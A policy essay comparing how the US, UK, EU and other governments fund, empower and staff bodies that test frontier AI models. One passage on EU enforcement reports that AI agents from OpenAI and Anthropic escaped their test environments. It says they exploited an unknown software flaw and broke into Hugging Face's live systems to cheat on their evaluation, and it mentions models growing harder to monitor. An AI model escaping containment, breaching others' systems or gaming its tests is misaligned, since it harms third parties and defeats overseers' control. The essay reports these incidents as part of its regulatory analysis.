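A government can stop a model's release without understanding the model, and the United States has been much better at stopping releases than at understanding models. The US center has about $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the whole budget would pay for at most 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

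The center has testing agreements with five developers. Even with that impossible maximum number of staff, it would have fewer than nine people for each developer, and they also assess Chinese models, write security guidance and represent the United States in international standards bodies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. The United States, which hosts most of the frontier developers, therefore has a much smaller dedicated testing body than the UK, which hosts a subsidiary and some offices.

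IFP thinks the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it, and $26 million for a minimal version. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, so the higher figure deserves some caution. The lower one is close to the $27 million the White House requested for fiscal 2027. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the center could use more resources.

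Transformer describes the people the center does have as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. But they had little say in the June decision. The center appears to have tested the recalled model days before it went offline, and officials briefed its director, Chris Fall, on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, though, the decision mostly came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months in the job.

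The developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable provide similar evidence. They list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. This doesn't prove that the center found nothing, since some of its work may be classified. The administration also reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, which prompted a letter of inquiry from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

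Access to a model also does not spread automatically through the host's government. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American power grids, hospitals and banks, still did not have Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to its first partners in the spring.

A defender of the hosting view can reply that American capacity may well be larger than the center's budget suggests. The center leads only the unclassified tests, and the June order gave the classified ones to the NSA and other agencies with far more money and staff. But the NSA was hiring codebreakers and hackers long before there were frontier models to test, so its expertise is better evidence for the value of security agencies than for the value of having the developers nearby.

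## The case for market size and legal powers

The European Union could not have done what Washington did to Fable 5 in June. It hosts no developer on the scale of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so most frontier models sold there come from abroad. But the EU has about 450 million people, and its companies buy a lot of software. On the market view, a government with a market this large can make scrutiny a condition of sale, and developers that want to sell there will open their models to officials.

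Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed the best-known version of this idea. She coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and expanded on it in a 2020 book of the same name. Companies that must meet a strict EU rule to sell in Europe often find it cheaper to meet the same rule everywhere, so EU standards on chemicals or data protection spread without a treaty.

### Bradford's conditions and frontier models

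Her argument needs five conditions:

- The market is too valuable to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the sanctions to enforce its rules.
- Politicians are willing to make the rules strict.
- The rules attach to something that can't move away, as consumers can't and capital can.
- Companies cannot cheaply run one version of a product for Europe and another for everyone else.

The EU has shown it will write strict rules. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it kept the August start date for enforcement against makers of general-purpose models.

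The EU market also seems valuable enough to influence companies' decisions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Meta was the main holdout. Signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer demands for information, benefits that are useful only to a company that plans to stay in Europe.

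It is much less clear that developers cannot avoid the rules. A developer can stay out of the European market or enter it late. Moving its headquarters doesn't help, since European consumers stay where they are and the Act covers any provider that places a model on the European market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. An AI company can block a region with little effort, whereas a car maker needs a second production line to treat Europe differently. If the AI company is short of computing power, it may even be able to sell the capacity it would have used in Europe to customers elsewhere.

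A developer can also keep a model off the open market everywhere, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in the spring. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an essay from the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the example of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which spent weeks asking for access to that model. The host state can also cut off supply, as it did with Fable 5, and the Commission had no say in that decision.

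Scrutiny requires less than the full Brussels effect, however. The EU needs a model to be on sale in Europe, but it doesn't have to make OpenAI follow European rules in Texas. Whatever EU testers learn will hold for the same model elsewhere.

By contrast, a government needs no market power to examine an open-weight model. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. CEPS treats this as a failure of market power, which is true of the EU's ability to control the model but not of its ability to examine it.

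### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, face its strictest duties for such models. They must assess and reduce risks, including catastrophic ones. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission, which enforces them through the EU AI Office, could not do so until 2 August 2026.

Article 91 allows the office to demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. The office can do this to find out whether the provider is complying, even without evidence of a breach. The provider's staff compile the technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model, which leaves officials to check them.

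Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the answers it received under Article 91 are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can then request access through an API (the interface through which software calls a model) or other technical means, including source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

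The office's staff can run the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts from the panel or elsewhere. An EU implementing regulation sets out how the Commission chooses them. Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so the office's strongest safety tool depends on its ability to test models or find someone who can. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as in European competition cases.

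Fines back all three powers. Under the legal text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that refuse information or access face the same maximum fine as for other breaches, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusal, 1% of turnover.

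Neither the UK institute nor the US center can threaten anything like this. But they usually start by examining the model, while the EU AI Office normally starts by reviewing paperwork and has to justify going further.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can fine it for not answering only after sending another.

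In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent safety questions to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with several. She did not name the recipients. More than 30 companies had received questions about copyright, she said. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, which makes the safety effort look bigger than it was.

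Officials asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. They also asked how much access developers give external evaluators. The office had just gained the right to demand access for its own tests.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about these incidents from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds that the EU AI Office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

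The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, the EU has used only the lightest of its three powers on the two companies.

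That isn't slow by the Commission's standards. The EU's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Frontier models change faster than social networks, and two newer models had superseded GPT-5.6 Sol within four months of its launch.

### Tests before release

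The Act may not cover the incident behind some of these questions. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did it to cheat on their evaluation.

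Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so legal experts doubted in October that the Commission could act. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which seems to describe an attack on a real company, but the drafters seem to have had planned field trials in mind.

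The Commission may also be able to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg. On this reading, a company with a powerful model on sale in Europe must manage the risks properly, and a test that ends in a break-in is evidence that it didn't. The argument looks weaker for a model that Europeans could not yet buy, so timing could matter for Sol, which went on general sale in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the breach.

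The same boundary limits what the office can learn, because a condition of sale applies only once there is something to sell. The UK institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra early because OpenAI agreed to it, and Article 92 probably would not have entitled the Commission to do the same. European law gives officials a firmer right to examine a model than British officials have, but they probably have to wait longer to use it.

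### The people who would do the testing

Published figures for the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140 because they count different things. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the whole office had more than 140 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office also promotes the use of AI and handles other parts of the Act.

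In late July, Stan gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models, which seems to be the same safety unit. Neither source explains the difference of a few people, which could come from counting on different dates or including staff on loan. The relevant comparison is therefore between about 40 people in this unit and the UK institute's 100 or more technical staff. Those 40 also have to read the replies to the information requests.

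The unit has struggled to recruit. It had no head, and the AI Office had no lead scientific adviser, when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the adviser's post, and his job includes supporting model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

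Outsiders can make up part of the shortfall. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents. It can also call on the Scientific Panel. But the Act requires the experts the Commission appoints to be independent of AI providers, and Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models. The Commission also needs staff of its own who can judge whether a contractor's evaluation is any good.

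Pour Demain, an AI policy non-profit, recommended in a report that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as now. In November it joined two other groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, the letter calls for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market, and for the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it. For the most demanding duties, the EU currently relies on the companies' own declarations.

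More testers would not remove that dependence entirely. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers also decide what counts as a result. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI scored the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI's choice was cautious, and the company disclosed it, but another developer could score refusals as failures and make its model look safer. Martino Lena wants the EU AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgments, so that it can compare them.

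In October, Hungary's government circulated a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join companies' work in their laboratories while models are still being developed and tested. They would assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a model. Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, argued for the plan again before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December and said that developers' voluntary commitments were not enough (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

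Unlike adding staff in Brussels, the plan would close the gap before release. But most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry. The companies would have to invite them in, or the EU would have to bar from its market any model that its team had not followed from the start. Barring models would test how much developers value the European market far more severely than requesting documents does.

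## The case for public money

Hiring more testers costs money, in Brussels or anywhere else. On the public-money view, this explains most of the difference between governments. Rich states can afford to examine frontier models, while poor states can't and so rely on what others tell them. Britain's record fits this view. Its institute has one of the largest known budgets in the field, and in November it ran a test that few other governments could have attempted.

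### What the money buys

Staff are probably the largest expense. The US center has 34, according to the office of South Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon, as reported in ZDNet Korea (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each, they would account for about $12 million of the center's roughly $15 million.

Testers also need enough computing power to run large models repeatedly. South Korea's institute has five GPU servers (machines built around the chips that run AI models), two of them rented from a private cloud. Lee's office considers five too few to properly test trillion-parameter models or models with no safeguards. The UK institute can use public computing, most of which is presumably funded outside its own budget. A government without public computing would have to pay for machines too, so copying the institute would cost more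 than its budget. The British government is also funding a twentyfold expansion of its public AI computing, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

Secure facilities are harder to price because much of the cost is the time of specialists, including outside contractors like those who worked on Zero Energy.

Grants pay for research that an institute can't do itself. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund, run by the UK institute, that awards up to £200,000 per project. The fund can therefore support at least 25 projects.

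Canada's institute relies more on outside researchers. It divides its research between grants managed by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and projects at the National Research Council, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The work covers evaluations of AI models, deepfake detection, safe robots and dialect bias. It may be valuable, but much of it doesn't give officials anyone who could test an unreleased model at short notice.

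### Five institutes' budgets

Lee's office put the 2026 budget of South Korea's institute at ₩8.9 billion. It gave figures of about ₩23.2 billion for the US center and about ₩121.6 billion for the UK institute. It also said Japan had used a supplementary budget to raise its related spending above ₩80 billion. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) implies an exchange rate of about ₩1,480 to the dollar. At that rate, South Korea spends about $6 million, the United States about $16 million, Britain about $82 million and Japan at least $54 million. The American figure is close to the Institute for Progress's, which is some reason to trust the others. Canada's average of C$10 million a year is about US$7 million.

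The British institute's budget was due to shrink. DSIT (2025), the department that funds it, allocated £66 million for 2025/26 but planned only £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". That flat sum would buy less each year as pay and prices rose. The government's extra £120 million should more than make up for the cut.

This is a small expense even for Britain. The original plan gave the institute about 0.4% of the department's research budget over four years. The Met Office, the national weather service, gets more than five times as much in 2026/27.

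### A study of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) makes a broader comparison, assessing how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme behind it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference organisation, and China is one of the countries assessed.

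The researchers searched public documents for evidence on 22 indicators in six areas, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026. They gave each of the 24 countries one of five grades on every indicator and treated the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements". In institutions and organisation, 51% of the grades were in the top two, compared with 34% in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming and similar tests, and only five had them for controlling how AI systems are deployed.

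This pattern fits the public-money view, since a government can publish a strategy or name a lead ministry at little cost. The study links uneven progress on safety research and red teaming to their dependence on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment.

Income matters too, though less consistently than the view implies. The 13 high-income countries were substantially better prepared overall than the other 11. But the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), which were weaker mainly in technical evaluation and accountability. According to the study, income levels "do not fully explain" the differences.

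Three countries are too few to show much about poor states, and the income groups are a rough guide to what a government can afford. The World Bank sorts countries by income per person, but an institute's budget depends on how much the state can raise in total. India has a low income per person but an economy about as large as Britain's, so it could match the UK institute's budget by spending a similar share of GDP.

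The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know which governments can test a model. The researchers checked whether a country had a public budget for AI governance but did not grade its size, so C$10 million counts the same as £60 million. They also gave countries credit for red-team results from domestic companies, so a government could score well on testing because a local developer published a safety report, even if no official had examined the model. Secret tests earned no credit, and a "No" meant only that the researchers had found no evidence. The red-teaming result therefore describes a country's whole AI sector, and the share of governments that can run such tests themselves is probably lower.

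### What Britain's effort would cost elsewhere

Measuring the budget of Britain's institute as a share of GDP gives a better idea of which countries could afford a similar one. The £60 million planned for 2026/27 is about 0.002% of British GDP, which was about £3 trillion in 2025. The table applies that share to four other countries, using rounded GDP figures and exchange rates.

| Country | GDP in 2025 | Budget at Britain's share | In US dollars | Actual yearly budget |
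|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$3.2 trillion | C$64 million | $46 million | About C$10 million |
| South Korea | ₩2,600 trillion | ₩52 billion | $35 million | ₩8.9 billion |
| Singapore | S$750 billion | S$15 million | $12 million | Unknown |
| Kenya | KSh 17 trillion | KSh 340 million | $2.6 million | Unknown |

Canada and South Korea each spend about a sixth of what they would if they spent the same share of GDP as Britain. A 10% error in the GDP figures would barely change that, and counting any of the new £120 million would widen the gap. The United States is further behind. At Britain's share, the US center would get about $600 million a year, about 40 times what it gets now, although this comparison leaves out whatever the NSA and other agencies spend on classified tests.

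Spending Britain's share of GDP would not buy Singapore or Kenya the same institute, because a small country needs roughly the same test network as a large one to examine the same model. The Institute for Progress estimated that a minimal version of the US center would cost $26 million a year. Canada and South Korea could fund that with the same share of GDP as Britain. Singapore would need a little more than twice that share, which is still less than 0.005% of its GDP, while Kenya would need ten times the share.

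The American estimate may be too high for Nairobi, where pay is lower. But Kenya would have to buy its computing at world prices, and the few people who can test frontier models could work almost anywhere.

### Rich states with small institutes

Money, then, is not what limits rich states. South Korea is the clearest example. Its AI budget for 2026 was a record ₩9.9 trillion, and the science ministry planned to secure 260,000 advanced GPUs. The safety institute's budget was less than a thousandth of the AI budget.

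The gap was set to grow in the 2027 budget plan. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported figures that another lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, had obtained from the ministry. The ministry planned to spend ₩6.149 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure and ₩27.4 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. Safety spending was rising by 36% in a year, but spending on performance and infrastructure was rising by 116%.

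Both lawmakers wanted more spending on safety, so they had reason to choose striking comparisons. The safety category also covers deepfakes and ethics as well as model testing. Even so, the sums are very unequal. South Korea could match Britain's share by giving its institute another ₩43 billion a year, about 1% of the ₩3.85 trillion it planned to spend on GPU servers.

Canada made a similar choice on a smaller scale. The federal AI package that gave Canada's institute C$50 million also included C$100 million to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

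A rich state that decides to spend more may still not get testers quickly. In December 2025 a committee of Japan's ruling party called for the country's institute to use Britain's as a benchmark and to grow from 30 people to 60 as soon as possible. The proposal, in a Cabinet Office document, also called for stable funding and pay above civil-service rates. Nine months later, Lee Jeong-heon's office counted 31 staff at the institute. The target for the year was still 60, and the long-term aim was 200. If the figures are comparable, Japan had at least $1.7 million for each member of staff, while Britain, with about 200 people, had about $400,000. Some of the Japanese money may be for equipment or later years, but the budget had clearly grown faster than the team.

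South Korea also struggled to staff a different AI unit, which was meant to build public services. The unit advertised 26 expert posts and chose 11 people, four of whom withdrew, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. People in the industry blamed low pay. The opposition then cited the empty posts as one reason to cancel the unit's entire ₩6.8 billion operating budget for 2027. A safety institute that cannot fill its posts could lose its funding for the same reason.

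### Rising costs and poor states

The case for public money may grow stronger as models improve, because better models are harder to test. Models have now beaten Zero Energy, so the UK institute has to build a harder test. More capable models can also work for longer on a single task, so a full test may need more computing power and more days of experts' time. A budget that only maintains current operations would therefore become too small.

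Some costs are falling. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy typically cost less than half as much as its predecessor's. The expensive part is paying specialists to build a new test each time models beat the old one.

Rich states could afford to spend much more on examining frontier AI. Even if the cost of Britain's institute doubled, it would be only £40 for every £1 million of GDP. Rich states would have more trouble finding enough specialists, as Japan already has despite having the money.

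A lack of money limits what a poor state with a small economy can do. Kenya already belongs to the international network of safety institutes. But if it spent the same share of GDP on this work as Britain does, it could pay for only about seven technical staff at American rates, with nothing left for computing. It could use free software and open-weight models to study risks that matter locally, but a full programme of frontier tests would cost far more. Even with more money, Kenya would still have to persuade a developer to give it access to an unreleased model.

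## The case for flexible hiring and pay

Japan's safety institute has barely grown despite a sharp rise in its budget. People who have tried to recruit AI researchers for governments would probably blame hiring procedures and pay scales. In their view, these rules determine whether a government can use its money to hire experts, and Britain can test frontier models partly because its institute found a way round both.

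Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, holds this view from experience. In the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), she says a special hiring process lets the institute compete for researchers sought by companies worldwide. She and her colleagues designed the process with the Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service. The Commission agrees with her, but neither is an independent judge of the process.

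American writers on state capacity have reached a similar conclusion by watching their own government struggle. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that slow hiring, pay ceilings and conflict-of-interest rules keep AI experts out of federal jobs. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, makes the same argument.

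### Open competition and its exceptions

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the British government to choose civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, a department must advertise the job publicly, and a panel of at least two people must assess every candidate against the published criteria. The panel ranks those who are good enough, and the department has to offer the job to the person at the top. To pay more than 20% above the advertised salary, the department needs the Commission's approval.

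If a department skips these steps, the people it hires may not be legally employed. In 2017 an appeal tribunal treated the contracts of some teachers as void because the prison service had taken them on without a fair and open competition, according to Old Square Chambers' *Civil Service Employment contracts void* (2017). So AISI can't hire a researcher it meets at a conference and complete these steps afterwards.

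Open competition is a good defence against patronage, but it doesn't bring many outsiders into senior posts. In the senior competitions chaired by its commissioners, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report for 2024–25, 74% of the candidates good enough to appoint already worked in the civil service and only 13% came from the private sector. This may be partly because few outsiders apply.

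Section 12 of the Act allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission has defined ten, including temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and highly specialist skills. Departments can make most of these appointments themselves, but only for up to two years and below a pay threshold. Longer or better-paid appointments need the Commission's approval. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, the Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, put the threshold at £97,000 and gave AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

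AISI pays many experienced engineers more than £97,000. Under the normal procedure, it would have to send the Commission a separate business case for each one it hired by exception.

### Class approvals

AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission, the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. That sounds fast even for a technology company, and AISI's own advertisements describe up to six stages of selection, but a candidate with several offers won't wait while officials write a business case.

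The solution was a class approval, in which the Commission approves a set number of exceptional appointments of a particular kind before the department has chosen anyone. The department can then make an offer as soon as it finds the right person. In return, AISI must keep to limits on the type of role and on how it selects people, which must include technical and behavioural interviews. It must also regularly report the details of each appointee to the Commission.

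The Commission allowed a small number of posts at first and raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved. It has since given class approvals to other organisations. It issued ten across government in 2024–25, including one for Australians joining Britain's nuclear submarine programme.

Some of the results are public. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 33 appointments that departments reported between April and October 2025, and 15 of them were at AISI. Those 15 people, all on 24-month temporary appointments, include research engineers, software engineers and their managers, a chief information security officer, and the heads of testing and alignment. The other 18 people were secondees, including 12 lawyers on loan to the competition regulator.

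AISI was therefore the only body on the list that used the procedure to hire temporary staff directly. It made at least 15 exceptional hires in those months, and possibly more, because the list leaves out people paid below the threshold and anyone whose name the government withholds for confidentiality. Fifteen well-paid specialists in about half a year is a lot for an institute with a little over 100 technical staff.

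The legal basis for AISI's appointments doesn't quite match its main argument, which is that the skills it needs are scarce. One of the ten exceptions covers highly specialist skills, but all 15 appointments used the exception for temporary staff, which departments justify by saying that the need is urgent or the job is short-lived. Testing frontier models isn't a short-lived job, so AISI has to rely on urgency, which gets harder to argue as an institute gets older.

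### What the institute can pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff on its *Misuse Red Team*, which attacks the safeguards on frontier models, a base salary plus a "technical allowance". A September 2026 advertisement for the team lists total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the allowance adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605, so AISI can nearly double someone's pay without raising their base salary. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary to the employee's pension and nothing on the allowance, which saves about £20,000 a year on each person at that level.

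These salaries still don't match the industry's. The America First Policy Institute cites a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, while £145,000 is about $190,000. AISI competes for staff in London, where companies generally pay less, but the gap is probably still large. According to TIME's *Jade Leung*, Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the institute in October 2023. She said the move was worth it because a body representing the public should be making decisions about how to govern AI.

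The allowance therefore complements researchers' sense of mission. Someone willing to do public-interest work for half an industry salary might not do it for a fifth, especially with a London mortgage.

The allowance creates large pay gaps within the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advertisement offered a policy specialist £54,415, less than the most junior researcher on the red team would earn. The salary range for the institute's *Director AISI* post started at £100,000 in June 2026, so a mid-level researcher on £105,000 could earn more than a new director.

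### Nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. For other jobs it has to follow the civil service's nationality rules, which broadly admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. This freedom in technical hiring matters a great deal because the field's experts come from all over the world.

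Security vetting also narrows the choice of candidates. Everyone has to pass a criminal record check and a baseline check. The two middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, developed vetting, usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to join AISI could start testing models fairly soon but would probably have to wait two years for clearance for more sensitive work.

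Hiring restrictions are tightest in the areas that might cause the worst harms. An AISI job in chemical and biological research required developed vetting, which largely limited it to UK nationals, according to the advertisement in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. A few management posts are also closed to most people in industry. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* post, which expired in April 2026, involved recruiting researchers from frontier AI companies but was open only to people who already held security clearance.

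### Federal ceilings and special authorities

The main US federal pay scale caps salaries at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses can raise the total to $250,600. The salary cap is about the same as AISI's top salary for researchers, and the total with bonuses is well above it. Britain's advantage therefore can't come mainly from higher pay, even though people often blame the federal limits for Washington's shortage of AI experts. But federal salaries probably look worse when compared with what American companies pay.

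Speed and access to industry staff may matter more. The Institute for Law & AI examined three routes for bringing in outside experts quickly:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits and share the cost of their salaries, but it excludes companies, where much of the expertise is.
- Expert and consultant appointments can bring in people from companies, but they may not do work that regular employees already do.
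- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency can't share the cost with another employer.

Even these routes usually take three to six months. Some national security work also requires clearances that only US citizens can get. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year.

The US center, CAISI, has better tools for hiring and pay than most agencies. It advertised a job on its Frontier Assessment team under "direct-hire authority", which lets managers skip the usual ranking of candidates. The job can last up to four years if extended. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has its own performance-based pay system. CAISI also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

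Some of the old bureaucracy remains. The job involves testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but the government classifies it as information technology, so applicants must show experience of "customer service". New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. Someone with a secure job at a laboratory might hesitate to take that risk on top of a pay cut.

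The Trump administration has tried to recruit technologists on a much larger scale. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. The America First Policy Institute reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. That suggests many technical people are willing to work for the government. But most agencies need them to build software, and very few applicants will know how to test a frontier model.

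### Grades and competitions in Brussels

The EU AI Office hires under the EU's Staff Regulations, which apply across the institutions. Permanent officials normally enter through open competitions. Candidates who pass join a reserve list and must still find a department with a suitable vacancy. The Commission can hire contract agents more quickly, but it generally can't keep them for more than six years. Their pay follows a fixed scale of grades and steps, so AI Office managers can't offer a British-style allowance to a specialist with scarce skills.

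Officials and contract agents must normally be citizens of an EU country. Exceptions are possible, but the rule excludes most American and British researchers, including many who have worked at frontier laboratories. Member states can lend experts to the Commission while continuing to pay them. That helps only if national governments have people who can test frontier models, and few do.

| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
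|---|---|---|---|
| Faster route | Class approvals | Direct-hire authority | Contract agents |
| Length of appointment | 24 months, longer with approval | Up to four years if extended | Usually up to six years |
| Top technical pay | £145,000 (about $190,000) | $195,200 on the main federal scale; $250,600 with bonuses | Fixed by grade; comparable figure unknown |
| Time to hire | Unknown | Unknown; three to six months on other fast federal routes | Unknown |
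| Nationality | Almost any for technical jobs; vetting can narrow this | US citizens only for security clearances | EU citizens, with exceptions |

The missing entries in the row on time to hire are a problem for the whole argument. Supporters say flexible rules make hiring faster, but the Commission's account of AISI includes the industry's hiring speed but not AISI's.

### Short contracts, old employers and fairness

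A 24-month appointment is short for this work. Preparing Zero Energy alone would have taken about a fifth of such a contract, and some of the knowledge is lost when the people who built it leave. The approved terms of the first specialists on the 2025 list will end by about spring 2027.

The Commission usually agrees to extensions. In 2024–25 it considered 49 requests to extend appointments above the pay threshold and refused only two. Departments can also make temporary staff permanent after a fair assessment. The contracts probably push out fewer people than their length suggests, but researchers may still prefer an employer that can keep them without asking a regulator.

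Senior people do leave AISI. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and quotes both on how exciting it is to work there. This doesn't show that they left because of contracts or pay.

Movement between laboratories and government also creates a risk of conflicts of interest. AISI's technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its red team shares its findings with all three companies. Former employees know how laboratories train models and where the weak points are likely to be, but they may still own shares in a company they are testing or hope to return to it.

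The US government is strict about this. Staff at the US center must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after, and federal rules can require experts to sell their shares in technology companies. Both American think tanks count these rules among the reasons experts stay away. An expert's shares in a company like Anthropic or OpenAI may be worth far more than several years of federal salary.

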